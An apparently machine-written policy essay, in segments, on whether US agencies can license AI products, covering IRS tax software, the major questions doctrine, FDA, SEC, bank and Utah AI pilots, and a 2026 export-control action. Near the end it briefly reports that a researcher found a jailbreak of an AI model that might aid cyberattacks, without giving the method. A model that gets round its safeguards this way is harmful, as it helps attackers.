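Checking the narrower laws means looking for limits that the agency's new reading would let it avoid. In the tariff case, other tariff statutes set caps and time limits and required investigations. One allowed a surcharge of at most 15 percent for 150 days. If the emergency law allowed any tariff for any length of time, presidents could use it to avoid those limits.

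The hypothetical certificate would serve a similar purpose to the penalties for preparers. Under the guidelines it applied in the 1985 ruling, the IRS was supposed to consider what kind of error the preparer had made, how often the preparer made errors, how much they mattered, and the preparer's normal office practice. But with a certificate, the IRS could shut a company out of the market without showing negligence.

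Some overlap between laws is harmless because, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Loving*, lawmakers sometimes repeat themselves to remove any doubt. An agency's reading is hard to defend when it would make a whole set of narrower laws unnecessary.

Past practice is hard to apply to AI. An agency could not have regulated a product that did not exist, so its silence about generative AI before 2022 is not evidence either way about its power to regulate it. A fairer comparison is with the nearest older product, which for AI tax services is ordinary tax software. The IRS has treated some software sellers as preparers since 1985, and it has penalized preparers without claiming that sellers need its approval before they put a product on the market. When large tax companies added AI assistants, the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) warned the public that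 the answers might be wrong. An agency without power over the sellers would be expected to warn customers, but a cautious agency with that power might also start with a warning.

One precedent may not outweigh a long period in which the government did not claim a power. President Nixon imposed a 10 percent surcharge on many imports in 1971, and government lawyers later defended it under the predecessor of the emergency law that President Trump used. Roberts gave that precedent little weight because the surcharge had lasted less than five months and Nixon had originally relied on other statutes.

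### Scale and the major questions doctrine

MoneyLion's *How AI Is Changing the Way Americans File Taxes* reports a March 2026 survey by the software company Qlik in which 11 percent of people who had filed a return said they had used an AI chatbot. A software vendor's survey is weak evidence, but the IRS receives more than 160 million individual returns a year, so even half that share would mean millions of people. The certificate would also affect large tax software companies, most of which now use AI somewhere in their products.

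A court would also consider the principle behind the rule. If section 330 let the IRS license AI tax software, it would let the IRS license all other tax software, and human preparers too. In the tariff case, Roberts considered the power the president claimed, which covered tariffs of any size on any product, and not only the tariffs he had set.

Scale matters because the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for agency actions of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court's most useful decision for licensing is *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (June 2014), which concerned permits.

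The Clean Air Act requires permits for large sources of pollution, which it defines as those emitting at least 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that greenhouse gases counted toward these thresholds. Usually only large industrial sites emit 100 tons of other pollutants, but many ordinary buildings emit that much carbon dioxide by burning fuel for heat. The EPA estimated that the number of sources needing one type of permit would grow from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million. To avoid this, it raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to many thousands of tons.

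The Court held that the EPA could not require a permit on the basis of greenhouse gases alone. An agency that claims to find a vast new power in an old statute should expect courts to be skeptical, and it cannot fix the problem by changing the numbers Congress chose. But the Court let the EPA require greenhouse gas controls at facilities that already needed a permit because of other pollutants.

This distinction applies well to AI. An agency that already runs a licensing system has a fair chance of adding conditions about AI for the people it licenses. It has a much weaker case for using AI as a reason to license people who never needed a license before.

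*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was the first Supreme Court majority opinion to use the term "major questions doctrine". The EPA had read its authority to base pollution limits on the "best system of emission reduction" as allowing limits that would shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The majority accepted that "system" could have that meaning but required clearer authorization from Congress for a decision of that size. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" the rules of loan programs did not authorize the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt.

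Two 2025 rulings show where the doctrine allows agency action. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Court upheld a rule that treated some kits for building guns at home as firearms, so their sellers needed the same federal license as gun dealers. Congress had created the license, and the agency had decided only that the statute covered certain new products. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* upheld a fund that pays for phone and internet service in poorly served areas. Justice Elena Kagan wrote there that Congress must give an agency more guidance when the agency's actions will affect the whole economy. That case concerns how much power Congress may delegate, and it matters mostly to people drafting a new AI law.

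### The dispute over what the doctrine requires

The Court's latest ruling, *Learning Resources*, left the major questions doctrine less settled than the number of cases suggests. All six justices in the majority agreed that the emergency law did not authorize tariffs, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine. Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that an ordinary reading of the law was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had written the *Loving* opinion as an appeals judge, dissented with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He thought the tariffs satisfied the doctrine and that it should not apply to foreign affairs.

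Barrett and Gorsuch disagree about what the doctrine is. Barrett sees it as common sense about how people give instructions. In an earlier case she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. A babysitter who then takes them to an amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel has gone too far, even if the children have fun. Gorsuch replied that the word "fun" plainly covers amusement parks. He thinks the trip seems wrong only because we expect an agent to get clear permission before doing something extraordinary, and that the Constitution requires the same of officials who use power that belongs to Congress.

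The difference between Barrett and Gorsuch could decide a close case. Barrett will accept less obvious clues that Congress meant to grant a power, and she will not reject a statute's most natural reading to leave a big decision to Congress. Gorsuch is willing to rule against an agency that has a good textual argument. He thinks the Court has often done so, as when it held that the word "drugs" did not cover nicotine.

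Critics say that nobody can tell in advance when the doctrine applies. Two former Federal Communications Commission officials made this argument about AI in Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023). They wrote that the Court had promised in *West Virginia* to use the doctrine only in "extraordinary cases", but had then applied it to housing, vaccination and student loans. The housing and vaccination rulings actually came before *West Virginia*, so the pattern was less sudden than they made it sound. They expected every company that dislikes a rule to call its own case extraordinary, and feared that years of uncertainty would discourage investment in AI companies that accept higher standards.

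They also wondered, with some irony, whether the doctrine was only a way to strike down Democratic policies. The ruling against President Trump's tariffs is evidence against that, although only three justices invoked the doctrine.

The best evidence of the doctrine's vagueness is a 2026 disagreement between Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, who both support it. They used the same four clues: whether the government had found a new power in an old statute, how it had read the statute before, whether the subject matched its expertise, and whether the language was oblique. By Gorsuch's account, Kavanaugh thought all four favored the president. Gorsuch thought three went against the president, and he accused the dissent of "grade inflation". If these two justices can reach such different results on the same facts, an agency's lawyers can hardly be sure of their own conclusions.

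Three of those clues would count against the hypothetical certificate. The clue about expertise depends on what the certificate tests. The IRS has the expertise to judge whether a program has computed a tax correctly, but it has no special knowledge of whether a model is secure against manipulation or likely to behave dangerously. A certificate limited to tax accuracy would therefore fare better than a general AI safety test from the IRS.

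The law professor Ronald Levin argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. He notes that nothing in the majority's opinions suggests that any of its six members would have voted differently without the doctrine, and that Barrett's version hardly differs from ordinary interpretation. This is a good reading of the tariff case, but it gives an agency planning a domestic license little reason for confidence. The three dissenters accept the doctrine and wanted an exception only for foreign affairs. With Roberts and Gorsuch, they make five justices who would require clear authorization for a large new domestic power, and Barrett also expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself.

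### What Congress left to the agency

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Herring fishermen brought the case because they objected to paying for the government observers on their boats.

Under the Court's ruling, agencies can still have discretion when Congress gives it to them. Congress can expressly let an agency define a term. For example, a wage law exempts some workers who provide companionship to elderly people and leaves the labor secretary to define the terms of the exemption. Congress can also tell an agency to fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In these cases a judge decides the limits of the agency's discretion, then checks whether the agency reasoned properly within them.

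In Section 330, Congress expressly left the Treasury to decide whether a representative has the qualifications to serve clients well. The Treasury can therefore set an exam for representatives, and a court would give it room to choose the questions. But Congress did not let the Treasury decide who counts as a representative. That question concerns the boundary of the Treasury's authority, and after *Loper Bright* the agency's opinion on it is not binding.

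An agency's opinion can still persuade a court. The 1985 ruling on software sellers is persuasive because the IRS gave its reasons and has left the ruling in place for four decades. A new claim that section 330 covers AI companies would lack that history.

Very general grants of rulemaking power are the hardest to classify. The Treasury would argue that a power to write "all needful rules" is the kind of flexible language the Court had in mind. A challenger would answer that this power lets the Treasury choose how to carry out duties in the tax code but not create a new one. The major questions doctrine would help the challenger against a rule as large as a license requirement for selling software, but the Treasury would have the better argument for a small rule about record-keeping.

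### Conditions on access to electronic filing

The IRS does have power over tax software at one point, its own electronic filing system, because companies need permission to send returns into it. The IRS (2003) told would-be providers to apply and pass a "suitability" background check, and it listed software developers among the types of provider. An older procedure that Tax Notes reproduces required developers of online filing software to give the IRS a copy of the product. Developers must also transmit test returns successfully before their software may file real ones.

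So an AI tax company that wants to file its customers' returns already needs the IRS to give it access. Could the agency make its certificate a condition of that access and refuse any AI that failed a test?

The IRS very probably can impose conditions that protect the electronic filing system. Congress told the IRS in 1998 to promote electronic filing and in 2009 required most paid preparers to use it. The IRS can hardly run such a system without setting the format of returns, identifying who sends them and checking that the connection is secure. It has also done so for decades, a past practice that its license for human preparers lacked. The IRS's *Revenue Procedure 2005-60* (2005), for example, set rules for providers that file corporate returns.

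Conditions on the quality of tax advice are much more doubtful. The system's early procedures, reproduced in Tax Notes, defined a software developer as someone who wrote software for formatting or transmitting electronic returns, which has nothing to do with how well the software interprets the law. The trial judge in *Loving* also refused to let the IRS rely on inherent power where Congress had defined a specific one. A challenger would argue that the IRS was bringing back the preparer license under another name.

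The practical effect of exclusion would strengthen that argument. According to Tax Notes, firms that prepare 11 or more income tax returns must generally file them electronically, so losing access to the e-filing system would come close to losing the right to do business. Consumers who use AI at home could still print and mail their returns, but few would pay for software that made them do so. The IRS tried something similar in 2011, when it made passing an exam a condition of having a preparer's number, and the court made it drop that condition.

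Even the security conditions could be challenged. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, suggested that Congress give the IRS explicit authority to set security requirements for the systems of preparers and electronic filing providers. A challenger would cite this suggestion as evidence that the IRS lacks that authority, though the IRS could argue that explicit authority would only confirm what it already had.

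How the IRS issues the rule also matters. It has often set conditions for electronic filing through revenue procedures, which it can issue without the public comment that a binding rule ordinarily needs. In 2022, in *Mann Construction v. United States*, a federal appeals court set aside an IRS notice that required taxpayers to report certain arrangements, because the agency had skipped public comment. The IRS should therefore take public comment on an AI condition that could exclude companies from the market.

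### What the IRS asked for in June 2026

The IRS directed its guidance on AI in tax work at people it already regulates. On June 24, 2026, its Office of Professional Responsibility, which disciplines tax practitioners, issued Alert 2026-19, titled "Introductory Guidelines for Responsible AI Use in Federal Tax Practice", according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*.

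The alert applies the existing rules in Circular 230 to lawyers, accountants and enrolled agents who use AI. They must check the facts, citations and calculations that an AI produces and may not rely on it alone. They must understand how their AI tools work and where the tools go wrong. They may put client data only into secure systems that their firm has approved. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* adds that a practitioner who bills for hours that AI saved may be charging an "unconscionable fee", which Circular 230 forbids.

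The alert imposes no duties on companies that sell AI. It affects them only because firms should vet the outside tools they buy, as National Law Review's *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) Issues AI Guidance* (2026) explains. A vendor may therefore have to answer questions from its customers. The alert also does not help taxpayers who buy an AI product directly, because no practitioner checks the work. It created no new rules for practitioners either. Western CPE, which trains accountants, pointed out that Circular 230 itself had not changed.

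Section 330 plainly covers an accountant who uses AI to answer an audit. The alert also calls for care in preparing returns, but that part has weaker legal support. *Ridgely v. Lew* held in 2014 that an accountant who prepares an ordinary refund claim is not yet practicing before the IRS. If the agency tried to discipline an accountant solely for trusting an AI with an original return, the accountant could cite that case.

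Also in June, the IRS announced that it would merge the Office of Professional Responsibility with the office that issues preparers' numbers. The new office will deal with both groups, but the merger gives it no more power over unlicensed preparers than the old offices had.

In Bloomberg Government's *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026), Ryan Costello, a former congressman who runs a consulting firm, wrote that the IRS can already set standards for AI in tax preparation without waiting for Congress. The agency has clearer authority for some of his four requests than for others. It could examine returns more closely when nobody had supervised the AI, since it chooses which returns to audit. It could probably also add a question about AI to the return, because it designs the form. It could require human oversight when a practitioner represents a client.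 But a ban on using AI for complex tax matters would run into the same problem as the certificate if it applied to the companies that sell the software.

### Which versions of the rule could survive

The IRS could keep some of what it wanted by changing whom the rule binds and what it forbids.

| Version of the rule | Source of power | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No company may sell AI tax preparation without an IRS certificate | Section 330 | Fails. Sellers are not representatives, and preparing a return is not practice before the IRS |
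| Paid sellers of AI that prepares returns must put an identifying number on them | The tax code's section on preparers' numbers | Good chance, if the IRS withdraws the excuse it gave software sellers in 1985 |
| AI software may not file electronically until it passes checks on security, identity and the accuracy of test returns | The laws on electronic filing | Probably stands, though the accuracy check is more open to attack than the others |
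| AI software may not file electronically until the IRS approves the quality of its tax advice | The laws on electronic filing | Doubtful. It resembles the license that *Loving* struck down |
| Practitioners may use only AI tools that meet an IRS standard when they represent clients in audits and appeals | Section 330 | Probably stands. It regulates the practice of representatives |

The IRS could protect the most taxpayers without a new law by using the check on electronic filing. The rule might read: "No software may transmit returns to the IRS until its seller has identified itself, passed a security review and filed a set of test returns correctly." It would apply to all tax software, with or without AI, so the IRS would not have to define AI or explain why old software was exempt. The agency could make the test returns harder as products took on more of the work, as long as the tests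 still checked whether the system received correct returns.

This rule would not cover an AI that only tells people what to write on their returns. A taxpayer could follow its bad advice, type the wrong figures into software that had passed every test, and file a return the system would accept.

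## Existing laws that already require permission, and how much AI they reach

The IRS failed to license tax preparers because no act of Congress let it refuse them permission. Other regulators can refuse permission, and some have used that power on AI for years. Each power covers something specific, such as a medical product or a firm that gives investment advice, so a company that is refused may still sell the same AI model for everything else.

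### Medical software

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars companies from selling most moderate- and high-risk medical devices until the FDA authorizes them. A device is roughly any non-drug product that its seller intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The seller usually has to show that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. For the riskiest devices, it must show safety and effectiveness directly, generally through clinical trials. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images.

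The FDA authorizes products one at a time, for the uses the seller names. A company with permission to sell a program that finds lung nodules needs new permission to sell one that finds strokes.

In 2016 Congress took some software that supports doctors' decisions out of the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four tests that a program must pass to qualify:

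- It does not analyze a medical image or a signal such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as lab results, a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

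A program that gives the doctor a ranked list of treatments for a recorded diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can avoid regulation as a medical device, but one that detects the irregular heartbeat in a heart trace cannot. Similarly, radiology software may draft a summary of what the radiologist wrote, but it becomes a device if it measures something in the scan. The FDA will also leave alone a program that estimates a patient's general risk of a future heart attack from a few ordinary facts, but not one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. A doctor who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning.

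Software that gives recommendations to patients does not qualify for the exclusion. In effect, Congress relied on the doctor's license instead of requiring one for the product, which only works if a doctor is between the software and the patient.

A general chatbot is not regulated as a medical device because its seller does not intend it for medicine, but that reason weakens as developers move into health. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA does not have to accept this statement, because it can also consider how a company markets a product and what the company knows about its use. But if the agency declared every chatbot a device because millions of people ask about their symptoms, it would be in much the same position as when it claimed power over tobacco.

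The FDA has recently relaxed its oversight. Its 2022 guidance treated a tool that gave the doctor a single recommendation as a device. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the agency will no longer enforce the law against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool passes the other tests. The FDA loosened its policy on general wellness products at the same time, and McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) predicts that more products will reach the market without review as a result.

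A decision not to enforce protects a company less than the exclusion Congress wrote. The FDA still regards the single-recommendation tool as a device and could start enforcing by issuing new guidance. To regulate software that Congress excluded, the health secretary would have to take comments and find that the software was reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Congress gave the FDA, but never the IRS, this kind of power to extend licensing to new products.

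The FDA's reading of the exclusion is also open to challenge. Covington notes that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, saw no clear statutory basis for some of its conditions. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide that question independently. The most vulnerable condition is probably the FDA's advice that a seller describe how it developed and tested its algorithm. The statute requires only that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and the FDA accepts that companies may make that possible in other ways.

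### Investment advice

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires businesses that advise people on securities to register, unless an exemption applies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) registers the larger firms, and the states register most of the smaller ones. The SEC can refuse an applicant with a record of fraud or certain convictions, but it gives no exam and does not test the firm's methods. It must grant the registration or start proceedings to deny it within 45 days.

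Investment adviser law applies to advice from software as it does to advice from people. Betterment and Wealthfront, which ask customers about their goals and then manage their money by algorithm, are registered advisers with a legal duty to act in their clients' interest. The SEC has a category for firms that advise only through an interactive website or app, and it lets them register at any size. It tightened the requirements in 2024, and since March 2025 a firm in this category has needed a working website or app that bases its advice on the personal information each client supplies.

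An AI that writes the same market commentary for every subscriber does not have to register as an investment adviser. The Investment Advisers Act excludes genuine publications, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court let a man keep selling stock newsletters under that exclusion, even though the SEC had revoked his registration after his criminal convictions, because the newsletters were not tailored to any reader's circumstances. A general chatbot falls somewhere between Lowe's newsletters and Betterment's tailored advice. Its answer about a user's own savings is personal, but its developer can argue that it charges for a general tool and is not in the business of advising on securities.

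The SEC has already tried once to stretch this law. Before 2004, an adviser with fewer than fifteen clients was exempt from registration if it did not present itself to the public as an adviser. A hedge fund counted as one client no matter how many people invested in it, so most hedge fund managers could stay unregistered. That year the SEC adopted a rule that counted each investor as a client. Phillip Goldstein, who ran a fund, challenged the rule in *Goldstein v. SEC*.

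In 2006 the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down. The manager advises the fund, decides what it should buy, and owes its duty to the fund. The manager does not advise investors on whether to stay in, and their interests may conflict with one another. The SEC had also treated the fund as the client since 1985. The judges understood why the SEC wanted to monitor a fast-growing industry, but held that it could not do so by changing the meaning of "client".

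*Goldstein* closely resembles *Loving* because in both cases an agency with a working permission system tried to extend it to a new group by redefining one word. *Goldstein* also suggests that a court would reject an SEC attempt to register the developer of a model that advisory firms use. The developer deals with the firm, and the firm advises the customer, so the customer is not the developer's client, just as the investor in *Goldstein* was not the hedge fund manager's client.

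In 2010, four years after the SEC lost its hedge fund case, Congress repealed the exemption for advisers with few clients, which gave the agency most of what it had wanted.

The SEC has addressed AI through the firms it already registers. In 2023 it proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest created by software that predicts or steers investors' behavior. The rule would have reached AI vendors only through their customers. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with thirteen other proposals.

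### Banks and credit unions

Bank regulators can inspect technology companies that work for banks, but they have no power to license them. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires another company to do work such as bookkeeping, posting deposits or statistical analysis, the bank's federal regulator may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator of the arrangement within thirty days.

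This power covers an AI that checks a bank's transactions for fraud or keeps its accounts. It does not cover the same AI when its maker sells it to a lender that is not a bank, or directly to the public. The developer of a general model that the bank's vendor has built on is a harder case, because the bank has no contract with the developer. A regulator could argue that the developer is covered because the act applies to services a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise". That argument is weaker for developers further down the supply chain, whose work looks less like something the bank has hired out.

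A vendor can start working for a bank without a regulator's approval. If examiners find serious problems later, the regulator's strongest option is to order the bank to end the contract. Regulators can also write rules for vendors directly. In 2021 the three main bank regulators required service providers to tell their bank customers promptly about computer failures that disrupt service for four hours or more. Guidance the regulators issued in 2023 tells banks how to choose and monitor outside companies, including AI vendors, but it contains no list of approved vendors.

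Credit unions do much the same work as small banks and have more than 140 million members. But their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), cannot examine their vendors. Congress gave it that power in 1998, amid worries that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium, and let it expire at the end of 2001. NCUA chairs including Debbie Matz and Todd Harper asked Congress to restore it. The Government Accountability Office has recommended the same since 2015, most recently in a May 2025 report on AI in finance. Credit union trade groups object that their members would pay for the examinations.

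In late 2023, a ransomware attack on one cloud provider disrupted about sixty credit unions. The National Credit Union Administration could question the credit unions, but it needed the provider's consent to examine the provider's systems. If an AI company sells the same fraud detector to a bank and a credit union, federal regulators can examine the company over the sale to the bank, but it can refuse an examination over the sale to the credit union.

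The NCUA asked Congress for the power instead of inferring it from its general duty to keep credit unions safe. A court would almost certainly have rejected that inference, because Congress had once granted the power and then let it lapse. Congress has not restored it so far, but the agency has not spent money on a program that a judge later shut down.

### Professional licenses

States license most professions and can prosecute someone who practices law or medicine without a license. One question is whether those laws already cover AI.

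Courts have applied licensing laws to software since the 1990s, with mixed results. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that the seller of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and leases, was practicing law without a license, and banned its sale in the state. Within months the Texas legislature exempted such software if it clearly warned that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and the appeals court threw out the ban. In 2007 another federal appeals court ruled against the owner of a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The site selected which of its customers' belongings they could protect from creditors and under which law. The court held that this was legal advice, but limited its ruling to the facts of the case.

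Neither seller could have solved the problem by applying for a license, because only humans can be admitted to the bar. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that most state medical and pharmacy laws also assume a human license holder. So an AI service either falls outside the profession and needs no license, or falls inside it and cannot get one. State licensing laws can ban an AI service or leave it alone, but they provide no way to test AI services and approve the good ones.

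Several legislatures have made the ban explicit. In 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork. California now forbids AI products to imply that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, and lets the professional boards enforce this. Legislators proposed more than 280 health AI bills in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July (Tanner 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

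### Utah's waivers

Utah's legislature created a third option in 2024 by passing the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements". Each agreement sets aside a state rule for one company so that the state can study the product in use. The agency that enforces the rule, usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign. An agreement initially lasts at most twelve months, and the office may extend it twice, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

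The acne pilot, which Nolla Health announced in October 2026, is the most ambitious use of this power so far because the AI starts new treatment. An adult in Utah opens the company's app, proves their identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. After ten to fifteen minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The service starts at $4.99 a month.

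Human review loosens in three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. The AI then issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews each case afterward, at least weekly, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, a physician checks a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the AI passed to a human. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

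The limits on what the AI may do probably protect patients more than the reviews. It may prescribe only mild treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and never isotretinoin, a far more dangerous acne drug. It must turn away minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. These limits matter because the pilot can show that the AI usually agrees with doctors but is too small to detect rare harms. Even if none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, which would be alarming for an acne cream.

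The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession" and that every prescription goes out under a human physician's license. However, Nolla could not lawfully do what it does without the agreement, so it holds a license, in the sense used here, for one product. That license is unusually weak because the state may end it at any time, for any reason, and the company has no property right in it.

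Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla must still obtain any other permits it needs, including federal ones, and may not disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. The FDA is the most obviously relevant federal agency. The app scans faces to treat acne, so it uses images acquired for a medical purpose, and it deals directly with patients. Under the FDA's own guidance, either fact alone seems to make it a device. Federal law also requires prescription drugs to be ordered by a "practitioner licensed by law", which helps explain why a physician's name stays on each order. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let an AI count as that practitioner if its state and the FDA both authorized it.

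Utah's medical board could only advise on the state's first pilot, because the legislature had given the decision to the AI office and the licensing division. In the pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for $4 each under an agreement that began in October 2025. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern, and the state replied a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment.

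The pilot continued, but the state has tightened it. The state removed two drugs from the list and now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before the AI can work without advance review, instead of the 250 in total it had planned. Tanner reported that a human practitioner was still authorizing every request in November 2026. The state has meanwhile approved more pilots that could eventually run without human review. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, called this an expansion of a controversial program.

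A draft bill of November 24, 2026 would turn the exception into a standing requirement. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that any AI that takes a clinical action before a clinician reviews the case could operate in Utah only under one of these agreements. Checking only a sample of cases, or checking after the patient has received the result, would not count as review. Whoever controls the system, including its developer, could face a malpractice suit like a doctor's. The bill would create a true license for autonomous medical AI, and the office is asking the legislature for it rather than interpreting the 2024 act to include it.

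Other states may follow Utah or go further. Arizona and Texas have similar programs and Wyoming is preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model bill under which states would license companies to provide care by AI. A company would automatically get a provisional license based on its own sworn statement if the state did not decide within 90 days, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

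### How far the existing powers add up

Two 2024 surveys examined what the federal government could do about AI under existing law. The more optimistic one came from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group. *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* made more than 80 recommendations to the White House, the labor and education departments, and the housing and financial regulators. Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues argued in it that Congress was unlikely to act soon and that agencies should be ready to use every tool they had.

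The number of recommendations is a poor guide to whether agencies can license AI providers, because the power to regulate how an employer or a lender uses AI does not include the power to decide who may sell it. The table applies that distinction to the regulators described above.

| Who can refuse | What a refusal stops | What the AI company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Sale of one product for a medical use | Sell the underlying model for other purposes |
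| SEC | A firm's business of advising clients on securities | Supply its model to registered firms |
| Bank regulators | A bank's contract with a vendor, after the work has begun | Serve credit unions, other lenders and the public |
| NCUA | A credit union's own unsafe practices | Turn away NCUA examiners |
| State professional boards | Work that the state reserves for license holders | Sell tools to the license holders |
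| Utah's AI office and licensing division | One pilot | Sell AI that a clinician reviews before it affects a patient |

None of these regulators can stop a company from offering a general AI model to the public. That gap comes from how Congress and the states wrote the laws, and an agency that tried to close it alone would face the same objection the SEC faced in *Goldstein*.

Existing laws could influence AI developers indirectly, through their customers. A developer that wants to sell to hospitals and banks has to satisfy their regulators, or at least give its customers the evidence they need. If enough regulators asked for the same evidence, most large developers might produce it for every model. Federal purchasing could add to the pressure. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey by the Institute for Law & AI, rates conditions on federal funding as "reasonably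 likely" to be used. But a developer can avoid this pressure by staying out of regulated markets, and the companies least interested in safety have the most reason to do that.

Both surveys also leave open whether courts would uphold the powers they describe, the question that decided *Loving*. The Institute for Law & AI doesn't estimate how its options would fare in court, because too much would depend on the details. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues did not analyze the risk of lawsuits either, though they called doing so "a necessary precursor to action". They wrote shortly before *Loper Bright*, which they expected to go badly for agencies. Although theirs is the optimistic survey, they treated existing powers as a stopgap and wanted new legislation.

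The Defense Production Act came closest to covering AI developers as such. Under the Biden executive order, the Commerce Department used the act in early 2024 to make companies report on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. The department could demand this information because Congress had let the president collect it for national defense. Developers did not need the department's approval to release anything.

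The Federal Trade Commission can act against almost any company that deceives or unfairly harms consumers, but only after the conduct has begun. The Institute for Law & AI considers the agency unlikely to use its powers for licensing. The institute rated export controls highest, judging them "likely to be used further". These controls are the main exception to the pattern in the table, because they can require a license for a model itself, whatever the buyer plans to do with it.

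## The 2026 attempt to control AI model releases through export law

Under export law, the Commerce Department can require a company to get permission before it sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. In June 2026 the department used this power on two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off worldwide. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any judge had decided whether the law allowed it.

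### From a voluntary review to a compulsory license

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told security agencies to design a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

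The order cites no particular statute for this review. A voluntary program hardly needs one, since an agency may ask for cooperation it cannot compel. The section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that disclaimer covers only its own section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The order therefore left the Commerce Department's power to impose export controls unchanged.

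Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S*. Amazon soon told officials that one of its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

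On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that a named export now needs a license. The letter covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to all foreign persons worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

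The department had used such letters for years, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and had often followed them with public rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

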